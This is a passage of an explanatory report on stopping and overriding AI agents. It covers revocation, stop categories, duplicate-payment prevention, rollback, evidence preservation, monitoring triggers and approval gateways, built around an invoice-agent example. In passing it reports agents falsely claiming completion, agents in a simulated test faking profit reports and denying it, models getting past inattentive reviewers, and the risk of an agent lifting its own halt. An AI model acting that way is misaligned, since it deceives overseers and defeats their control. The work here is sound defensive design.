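In Zhu and Wang's solution, the operator first retires the authority the agent was working under, so that nobody can issue new permissions from it. Each service that could still carry out an action then adds a fence, a rule that rejects anything relying on the old authority. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority without a fence stopped an already scheduled action. With the fence in place, the service rejected the action, even after a restart.

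The operator also needs to know whether the halt has worked. Zhu and Wang's system reports that the work has stopped, that some of it is still live, or that there is not enough evidence to tell. It never counts a timeout as success. If a service gives no information about its pending jobs, the system reports that the evidence is insufficient.

Stopping everything connected to an agent can go too far, because a sub-agent may also be working for someone else. For example, a sub-agent that also checks invoices for the payroll department should lose its authority from the faulty run but keep its authority from payroll. Zhu and Wang allow this only when the payroll authority is sufficient by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a framework that ties an agent's technical permissions to its legal authority. In its simpler approach, revoking a permission invalidates every credential derived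 from it, including those of sub-agents, without relying on any agent to cooperate.

### How severe a halt should be, and how wide

The operator can throttle or pause the agent instead of ending the run immediately. Throttling slows the agent, so it can do less harm before a late stop takes effect. If a stop takes 60 seconds to work, an agent throttled to one payment a minute makes one more payment, compared with four at its normal rate. A pause blocks new actions and keeps the session record, so the run can continue if the alarm turns out to be false.

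Termination permanently ends the agent's process. Isolation cuts the agent off from other systems but leaves the process running for investigators to examine. One variant of isolation leaves only the connection to the model open, which requires a network that can filter traffic by host name. According to Podala Narasimha, Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services offered this filtering in late 2026, while Amazon's needed additional software.

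*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes suspended credentials from retired ones, with records kept for both. An accountant who only suspects a problem with an invoice agent can therefore suspend its credentials without erasing the evidence of what it did.

Podala Narasimha's kill switch for a serious incident uses one command to revoke the agent's identity, stop all its running copies, put it in network quarantine and end its sessions at the gateway. Each measure covers a way another might fail. If one gateway misses the revocation, for example, the agent still has no running process from which to call it.

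The scope of the halt depends on the source of the fault. If the account numbers became corrupted within one session, ending that session is enough, but if the supplier file is corrupt, every agent that reads it needs to stop. A company can make this choice only if it has given its agents separate identities. OpenPort Protocol also recommends an emergency switch that disables all agent access to an application, for incidents that leave no time to identify the agent responsible.

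### Making a halt last, and testing it

A halt has to survive a restart, since software built to recover from crashes may resume the run. Joshi warns that this can happen when a harness leaves a crash marker behind after a deliberate stop. The gateway should keep a record of the halt in permanent storage outside the harness and read it before accepting any calls. If the record is missing or unreadable, the gateway should refuse all calls.

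The controls also need to verify who is using them. Perez describes an agent that shut down for a stranger who had adopted its owner's display name. In the invoice case, a false order to stop would leave suppliers unpaid, and a false order to resume could restart the wrong payments. The controls must reject the agent's own credential, or the agent could lift its own halt. Joshi suggests testing this by sending the same command with a person's credential and with the agent's, and checking that only the person's succeeds.

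Authenticating the person who orders a halt takes time, which conflicts with the idea that anyone nearby should be able to hit an emergency stop. One compromise is to let many employees halt an agent but only a few restart it.

People need to rehearse halting an agent, because a stop can fail at moments that a simple test never reaches. Joshi recommends stopping a test run before a request to the model, halfway through a reply, while an approval is pending, during a tool call and during a retry, and repeats the test thirty times for the phases where timing errors are most likely. A single successful test is weak evidence that a stop works reliably, since one of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and Joshi never found the cause.

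A rehearsal should also measure the stop latency. The company could have the invoice agent send one cent to a test account every 15 seconds, ask an accountant without warning to halt it, and compare the time of the alarm with the time of the last payment on the bank statement.

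## What a halt leaves unfinished

A halt keeps the agent from acting again, but the effects of its earlier actions continue. When the accountant halts the invoice agent just after payment 100, ten strangers already have $2,000 each, and the bank may still be processing the last of those payments. Suppliers may have read emails announcing payments that never arrived. The ledger may be only partly updated, with an invoice marked as paid but still counted in what the company owes. Another agent may have already used the ledger to decide how much the company should borrow.

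A stopped system is not necessarily in a safe state, a condition in which the people in charge can leave it, and whatever depends on it, without further harm. They therefore have to bring the system to that state as well as stop it.

### When standing still is dangerous

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or partway through a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Operators shut the plant down in a fixed order, and automatic valves take over if a reading crosses a set threshold. Under US workplace safety law, a court that halts an operation because it is about to hurt someone must still let the operator shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

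A stopped system can also become dangerous later. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

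A halted agent can fail if its safe state depends on something the halt switches off. Suppose the agent's server also runs the program that tells the bank to keep disputed payments on hold. Shutting down the server would stop the agent but also release the payments.

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 shows what happens when many robotaxis stop at once. Traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff advise the car but do not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in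 the road for an answer.

Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data that city officials later cited (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of the cars blocked fire trucks and buses, and people had to move more than 60 of the robotaxis by hand. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that, in at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached the company.

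Stopping to ask is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of Waymo's cars did it at the same time, they blocked junctions and overwhelmed the people who were supposed to get them moving. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, a staged process closer to how operators shut down a refinery.

On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. That July, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded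 In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an immediate, uncontrolled cut in power and category 1 as a controlled stop followed by a cut in power. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. The table applies the categories to the invoice agent.

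| Category | Machine | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process and revoke its credentials immediately, even with a payment under way |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Block new payments, wait for the bank's reply to the last one and record it, then kill the process and revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Finish and record the current payment, then wait with the session and credentials intact |

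According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, operators may use the first two stop categories in case of danger, but category 2 only when changing the machine's operating mode. The same restriction makes sense for an agent, because a bug or an attack could cause a paused agent with working credentials to start paying again.

Category 1 usually suits the invoice agent best. The gateway can block payment 101 immediately, and the harness needs only a few seconds to record what happened to payment 100. The harness and gateway should do this without input from the model, and they need a time limit in case the bank never replies. If an attacker controls the harness, or the call under way is causing the damage, category 0 is better, even though it may leave actions unfinished or unrecorded.

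The order of the steps also matters. If the company revokes its only bank credential first, it may be unable to check the status of payment 100 or cancel it. A separate credential that can only look up and cancel payments avoids this.

Machines also coast after a stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the machines come to rest. For an agent, the equivalent precaution is to keep other programs from using its records until somebody has settled every outstanding call.

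### Between "payment sent" and "payment recorded"

Suppose a false alarm triggers a category 0 stop during payment 60, when the account numbers are still correct. A naive restart pays the supplier twice:

1. The harness sends the request for payment 60, and the bank moves $2,000.
2. The halt kills the harness before the bank's confirmation arrives, so the company's records still list invoice 60 as unpaid.
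3. Somebody restarts the agent.
4. The agent finds invoice 60 unpaid and pays it again.

The remedy is to attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request, such as "invoice-60". When the second request arrives, the bank finds it has already made a payment under that identifier, so it returns the original confirmation and moves no money. The agent can then record the payment and go on to invoice 61.

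Identifiers prevent duplicate actions only if the service, such as a bank, recognizes them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave two small Llama models 12 business tasks and dropped the confirmation after an action had succeeded. Retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Adding identifiers lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. In those three, which included wire transfers and subscription renewals, the duplicates disappeared. In five tasks whose services had no protection against duplicates, every retry duplicated the action.

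A careful agent could check the bank's list of transactions before paying again. This works if the payment already appears there, but a request can also be delayed and take effect after the check. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates. If an agent always finishes the job within *T* seconds when the original request is lost for good, it must resend the request within *T* seconds. Now suppose the original is only delayed by *δ* seconds, and the bank's list is up to *λ* seconds out of date. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent has the same information as if the request had been lost, so it resends the request and both payments go through.

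Waiting before the check helps only if the bank can guarantee that every request finishes within a known time. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs when every delayed request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs.

Li ran nearly 26,000 trials of agents on six simulated services. The table shows how often four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, duplicated an action before and after every service accepted identifiers.

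| Fault | Duplicates when few services accept identifiers | Duplicates when all do |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation is lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service reports an error although the action worked | 21% | 6% |
| The request is still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| A batch is interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When a confirmation was lost but checking could show whether the request had gone through, the six frontier models Li tested duplicated the request in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, so checking couldn't show this, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Better models therefore still need identifiers. The remaining duplicates in the right-hand column came from agents that had sent the first request without an identifier or changed the identifier when they tried again.

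The choice of identifier matters more after a halt than for an ordinary retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the identifier from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. That works for a retry a few seconds later. But if the company revokes the halted agent's identity and starts a replacement that afternoon, the same payment gets a new identifier, so the bank pays again. An identifier based on the invoice number would stay the same.

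Services may also delete identifiers. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business tools, keeps them for 24 hours by default. If the company halted its agent on Friday and restarted it on Monday, a bank with that setting would treat invoice 60 as new.

The identifier also helps if the halt comes during payment 101, which is on its way to a stranger. Suppose somebody then corrects the supplier file and restarts the agent. Without an identifier, the supplier receives the money, but the company has no record of the $2,000 that went to the stranger. Li's simulated billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated identifier if the details have changed. A bank with this rule would reject the corrected payment, and the company would learn about the first one.

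### Why restoring the agent can repeat the payment

Many harnesses save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that let it resume from an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back, from changes in the outside world, which software can reverse only in part. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before payment 60, the agent loses its memory of the payment, but the bank still has a record of it.

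Identifiers can fail to prevent a repeated action if the model makes them up. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B send money through a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. After a restore, the model invented a new reference number, so the bank accepted the transfer as a new one. All ten restored runs paid twice, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could crash the agent after each payment to collect another. Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that ensured an action happened exactly once.

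Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In two further trials, an agent obtained a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and then deleted it. After a restore, it used the same approval to delete another customer's data. Reusing the approval worked both times when the service checked only that it was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

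Zheng and colleagues propose a log outside the agent that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. The system would return the old result if the request matched an earlier action, and block the request if the recipient had changed. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this system, and the second model could make mistakes. For invoices, ordinary software could compare invoice numbers instead.

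### All-or-nothing transactions

Databases have long used transactions to prevent half-changed records. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the agent marks an invoice as paid and reduces the company's debt in one transaction, a halt between the two changes leaves both records as they were.

The bank is outside the company's database, so the payment cannot be part of this transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) addresses this by delaying outside effects. The agent works on reversible local copies and prepares its messages and payments, which the system releases only after checking the whole task. If all 240 payments were prepared this way, a check against the supplier file would find the 150 wrong account numbers before any money moved. If the agent were halted during preparation, the company could simply discard the batch.

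Some tasks don't allow this, because the agent needs the real result of one step before it can take the next. If it has to open an account with a new supplier and use the account number in a later step, it can't wait until the end to open the account.

### Reversing earlier steps in order

When an action has already taken effect, the company can try to counteract it with a new one, called a compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem described this approach for databases in 1987 as a "saga", a long task divided into short transactions, each paired with another that would reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate agent undoes them, starting with the most recent.

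Suppose the invoice agent adds a new supplier to the company's files, pays it $2,000 and marks the invoice as paid. To reverse this, the company marks the invoice as unpaid, asks for the money back and then removes the supplier. If it removed the supplier first, it might lose the details it needs to ask for the money back.

*SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs and outputs of each step, so a step can still be reversed many steps later or after the agent that took it has gone. This is useful after a halt, when the company should not let the faulty agent repair its own work. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action, and the model may invent one. Developers can avoid that risk by writing the reversal for each tool in advance, though this takes more work.

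A reversal can also stop halfway. If the harness crashes after requesting a refund but before recording the request, it may request the refund again when it restarts. Compensating actions therefore need identifiers as much as payments do.

Tallam notes that when several agents' actions are interleaved, reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. For example, restoring the whole ledger to its state before payment 91 would also erase whatever the payroll agent had entered since. Reversing the invoice agent's entries one by one is safer.

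### Effects that nothing can undo

None of these methods can undo a disclosure. If the agent emailed a supplier another company's bank details, deleting the email does not remove what the supplier has learned. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore explicitly accounts for disclosure when it classifies tool calls by how reversible they are. A refund does not fully undo a payment either, because the customer went without the money in the meantime, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. In the invoice case, the bank can ask for the ten wrong payments back, but the recipients may already have spent the money.

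Many actions are only partly reversible. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that services could offer an undo operation for each call and report its limits. Some services would allow an undo only for a certain time, and a cloud provider might shut down a server that the agent had started but not refund the fee. If one call sets off others, the whole chain can be undone only before the earliest deadline. After a halt, an accountant could use a list of these deadlines to decide which payments to try to recall first.

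An irreversible action can't be rolled back, so the decision to allow it has to come before the agent acts. Tallam's design sorts actions by whether the company can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The company should classify the actions itself. *Can You Undo It?* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's description mark it as read-only or destructive, but warns that these labels are only as trustworthy as their source.

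*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 published works.

### Preserving the evidence

Repairing the damage can destroy evidence of what went wrong. If the company restores the ledger before copying it, the entries that show which payments used corrupted account numbers are lost. The company should first save the ledger, the supplier file as the agent read it, the instructions and model version, every tool call with its result, and any approvals. It also needs a record of the halt, including who ordered it, when, and which calls were still outstanding.

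The agent's own account is not enough to establish what it did. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action. Perez describes a simulated test in which agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when asked. The gateway should therefore write its log somewhere the agent cannot change, and the company should compare that log with the bank's. In the case of the reused approval, the manager's record shows one permitted deletion and looks correct on its own. The company can find the second deletion only by comparing that record with the record of actual deletions.

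The record must also show that the run was cut short. *AI Agent Kill Switches* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a company that sells such controls, advises operators to record this and to suppress any notice of completion. Otherwise another agent might receive the notice and tell 240 suppliers that their money was on its way.

Good records also narrow down what needs repair. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the internal record that justified it. If each payment is linked to the supplier entry it used, the accountant can find the ten wrong payments without investigating all 100. But Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that fully set out what must be preserved after a stop.

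Some repairs can't wait until the investigation is finished. If the bank can recall a payment only within an hour, the accountant should request the recall immediately, while the copying continues. A recall adds to the bank's records without erasing the original payment. Restoring the ledger can wait until the copy is safe.

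## What sets off a halt

Every halt starts with a trigger, the signal or evidence that leads a person or program to act. In the invoice case, the trigger was a strange account number that the accountant noticed, though an automatic check against the supplier file would have caught payment 91. A spending limit of $480,000 would not have caught any of the wrong payments, because they were the same size as the right ones.

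A trigger does not have to end the run. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes monitoring that can set off an automatic safeguard or send the case to a person.

### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Input | Test | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person watching | Messages, logs and payments on a screen | Does anything look wrong? | An order to stop, or a question | Anything too fast to follow, or that happens while the person looks away |
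| A fixed rule | One tool call and its arguments | Does the call break a written rule? | Allow, hold or block | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| A budget | A running total of money, calls or time | Has the total passed the limit? | A pause or a slower rate | Harm that stays within the limit |
| A loop detector | The latest calls and their results | Is the agent repeating itself without progress? | A pause and a message to a person | Repeated harm in which every call is different |
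| An anomaly detector | Measurements of this run and of past runs | Is this run unusual enough? | A score, with an alarm above a threshold | Harm that resembles ordinary work |
| A model that judges the run | The record of the run as text | Does the run look unsafe or mistaken to the model? | A verdict or score, often with a reason | Facts missing from the record, such as the correct account number |
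| The agent's request for help | Whatever the agent has read and done so far | Does the model express doubt? | A question, and a pause until somebody answers | Mistakes the model doesn't notice |

Fixed rules suit harms that someone can describe in advance. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that may change how many copies of a service are running but may never set the number to zero. An agent can obey such a rule and still act unwisely, but broader rules cause more false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), which compares monitors for rogue agents, a set of fixed rules caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones.

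A narrow rule can be more useful, such as the check in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) that every figure an agent states matches a tool result it received. The check would catch an account number the model garbled, but not one that was already wrong in the file it read.

A narrow budget also works better. If the company allowed the invoice agent only $6,000 a day for accounts it had never paid before, payments 91 to 93 would use up the allowance and the gateway would block payment 94. Podala Narasimha proposes separate budgets for tool calls, spending, model use and the number of changes an agent may make in a given time.

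The same paper describes runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice, because they require no attacker. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a fault in a separate database, and each restart makes the outage worse. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person after several failed repairs of the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. Counting repetitions alone would not work for the invoice agent, which uses the same tool 240 times in normal operation.

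### Detecting unusual behavior

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* looks for anomalies with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, an established method for spotting a change in a stream of measurements. Each measurement gets a score *x* for how surprising it is. The method subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, adds the result to a running total *S*, and never lets the total fall below zero:

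new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose a payment to an account the company has never paid before scores 1 and any other payment scores 0, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 1.5. One payment to a new supplier raises *S* to 0.5, and the next ordinary payment brings it back to zero. From payment 91 onward, *S* climbs to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so the alarm sounds at payment 93.

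If the fault had corrupted only every second account number, the total would have alternated between 0.5 and zero for the rest of the run without setting off an alarm. An allowance of 0.25 would catch that fault at the third wrong payment, but two genuine new suppliers in a row would then set off a false alarm.

A more sensitive monitor can also take longer to raise the alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares monitors that watch a model solve mathematical problems and keep false alarms below a chosen rate. More elaborate statistical monitors caught more wrong solutions than a single threshold did, but they caught them much later. For the invoice agent, each minute of delay costs $8,000.

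Podala Narasimha suggests comparing an agent's requests with its usual pattern and watching for a jump in blocked calls, which may be a sign of prompt injection. The paper doesn't measure how often either signal is right.

### Asking a model to judge the run

Results for model judges vary widely. In *StepShield*, the best judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged only 5.6% of harmless ones, far better than the fixed rules. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that monitored several cooperating agents and had to raise an alarm as soon as something went wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43% of the sound runs, GPT-4.1 on 86% and the small Gemma3-4B on 98%. A small model trained specifically for the task raised them on only 2.4%, but it identified the right step in only 60% of the failing runs.

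Judges can do badly when the record is misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success after failing. On one benchmark, each method flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. The strongest judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% expected from picking runs at random. A simple classifier based on the words in the record found 72%, although half its alarms were false. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, and the judge took four seconds.

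An agent that falsely reports a job as finished is also unlikely to ask anyone for help with it. Probes that read a model's internal activity might give an earlier warning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research in which such probes predicted failure from the first round of work. However, the probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

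### Drift, where no single step justifies a stop

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the contents to a working file and sends the team an email that includes customers' personal details. A check that looks at each action separately would probably approve every step, but together the steps leak private data. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this pattern safety drift in *SafetyDrift* (2026). Perez considers drift a more common failure in realistic settings than open resistance to being stopped.

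A monitor can detect drift only if it keeps track of the whole run. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It checks each action before the agent takes it:

1. Fixed rules determine how the action would change these records. A language model handles the 15% or so of steps that the rules don't cover.
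2. Twelve more rules convert the records into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.
3. The monitor looks up the probability that a run of this type at this level will reach a violation within a set number of steps.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

The probabilities come from a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. Across all the tasks, a run at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of rising to elevated. A run at the elevated level had a 7% chance of a violation at the next step. The chance that a run at the mild level would reach a violation within two steps was therefore 0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07), or about 24%. Within five steps it was 46%.

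Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 runs to estimate the probabilities and the other 72 to test the monitor. It detected 36 of the 38 violations in the test runs, or 94.7%, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. It also flagged four of the 34 safe runs, or 11.8%. A model that judged each step alone detected 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it could also see recent actions, it detected 57.9% of the violations but flagged 47.1% of the safe runs.

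The type of task may explain much of the monitor's success. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every research and communication run and every data-handling run at the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor is about as accurate as this rule, and its main advantage is that it lets the early, harmless steps go ahead.

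The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't check the email's contents, so an agent that removed every personal detail could still count as a violator.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

More than half of the test runs in *SafetyDrift* ended in a violation. In ordinary operation, harm is likely to be much rarer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 steps a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

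- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000 a day

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes each, checking every alarm takes almost 34 hours of work a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 10,000.

More generally, let *p* be the share of steps that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless steps that it wrongly flags. Then:

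share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*StepShield* applies this formula to its test set, in which 8.1% of the runs were rogue. About 60% of the judge's alarms were real, as were 9% of the fixed rules' alarms. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, the same judge would raise almost 600 false alarms for every real one. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were false, and that share would also rise if harmful runs were rarer.

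False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of payments at random, a run of 240 correct invoices has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰). A company that ended the run at every alarm would therefore rarely complete a run of that length.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one costs little. Suppose each of the 100,000 steps is a $2,000 payment, and checking a flagged payment takes $2 of a clerk's time. Just under 1% of the alarms are real, so each check prevents an average loss of about $19, which makes it worthwhile to hold every flagged payment.

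Ending the run is harder to justify. If investigating and restarting it costs $500, a single alarm of this quality is not enough. Several alarms in a row may justify a halt, because they are stronger evidence of a fault and suggest that it will continue.

In the invoice case, the gateway could hold payment 91 because the account is new, hold payment 92 and slow the agent down, then pause the run at payment 93. If a clerk finds all three accounts are genuine, the company has lost only a few minutes. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor can likewise ask for a person's approval, suggest a safer action or add a warning to what the agent reads. The warning helps only if the model follows it.

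A second automatic check can reduce the number of alarms people have to examine. If it confirms 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about nine real and 50 false alarms remain each day, which take two hours to examine. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models reading the same record, misleading text in it could cause both to make the same mistake.

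The best threshold also depends on the stakes. Dhodapkar and Pishori recommend a more cautious one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. Technical standards and operating licenses specify when process plants should shut down, but Perez notes that companies running agents mostly decide this for themselves.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Holding an action for review helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Perez points out that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. In some experiments, models got past human reviewers as much because the reviewers had become inattentive and trusting as because the models were skillful. False alarms make this worse, since a reviewer who has just dismissed 100 of them is likely to dismiss the next alarm too.

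Even trained professionals with a clear rule often fail to stop. Airlines set limits on a plane's speed, rate of descent and other measures as it comes in to land. If the approach is outside those limits, it is unstable, and the crew is supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

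*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports on surveys of pilots and managers about why crews continue unstable approaches. Pilots thought the limits were unrealistic, and managers paid little attention to whether crews complied. According to FlightGlobal, crews that continued an unstable approach had also talked much less about possible threats than crews that went around.

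Not all of these landings were mistakes. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the existing guidance may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low, and pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around out of ten. But according to a study of 16 years of accidents in which planes ran off the runway, going around could have prevented 83% of them.

Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts where an airline can install them, and think these may be the single most effective remedy. They also want managers to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A company that runs agents could do the same by reviewing the alarms that staff dismissed as well as the halts they ordered.

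Alarms can also work like a dead man's switch. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for agents that belong to many different owners, which automatically freezes suspect work if people don't act on a warning. For the invoice agent, the gateway could pause the run if a clerk hasn't answered an alarm within ten minutes.

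## Overriding an agent's decisions

A clerk who answers an alarm about one payment may want to change that payment without ending the run. The clerk can do this in four ways.

| Form of override | When it acts | In the invoice case | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Before the action | The clerk refuses to release payment 91 | The supplier is still waiting for the money |
| Amendment | Before the action | The clerk replaces the account number and releases the payment | Payment 92 has the same fault |
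| Redirection | Between actions | The clerk tells the agent to take all further account numbers from a verified list | The wrong payments already sent |
| Reversal | After the action | The clerk asks the bank to return the $2,000 | The stranger may have spent it |

A gateway can enforce a veto or an amendment whatever the model does next. Redirection depends on the model following a new instruction, so it is safer to add a matching rule at the gateway, such as blocking any account that isn't on the verified list. Reversal relies on the rollback techniques described earlier.

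The agent's own record also has to include any amendment. If the gateway corrects the account number but reports only that payment 91 succeeded, the agent may email the supplier to confirm a transfer to the old, incorrect account number.

People override agents for reasons besides correcting mistakes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studied why people step in while an agent is using websites for them. Some wanted to fix errors or get the agent past a difficult page. Others had left out a detail, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, and realized it only when they saw the agent choosing a different brand. Some took over early because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

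### Holding an action for approval

With a few details filled in, the approval step in Podala Narasimha's gateway would handle payment 91 as follows:

1. The gateway suspends the call before it attaches the bank credential, so the payment can't go out while the clerk is deciding.
2. It shows the clerk who requested the work, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. Otherwise the clerk might approve a harmless summary, such as "pay invoice 91", of a call that would pay a stranger.
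3. If the clerk approves, the gateway computes a hash of the tool's name and arguments and stores it with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint of some content, and changing even one digit of the content produces a different hash. The agent therefore can't get approval for one account number and then substitute another.
4. The gateway gives the approval an expiry time, such as ten minutes. Without one, the agent could use the approval a week later, when somebody might already have paid the invoice by hand.
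5. Just before sending the payment, the gateway hashes the call again and compares the two hashes. It also checks that the approval is still valid and marks it as used, so that it can't cover a second payment.

If nobody answers, the request lapses and the invoice stays unpaid.

The preview of a server change can be a dry run, which works out what would change without making the change. A bank may not offer dry runs, but the gateway could look up the name on the receiving account and show it next to the supplier's, which would reveal the mismatch in payment 91.

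The hash can detect changes only to the data it was computed from. Suppose the agent asks to run a script called "pay-suppliers". If the gateway hashes only the script's name, the agent can rewrite the script after the clerk has approved it. The gateway should show the clerk the script's contents and hash those too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that handles this case for the company's coding agent. If the agent writes commands to a file and then tries to run it, the reviewer evaluates the commands.

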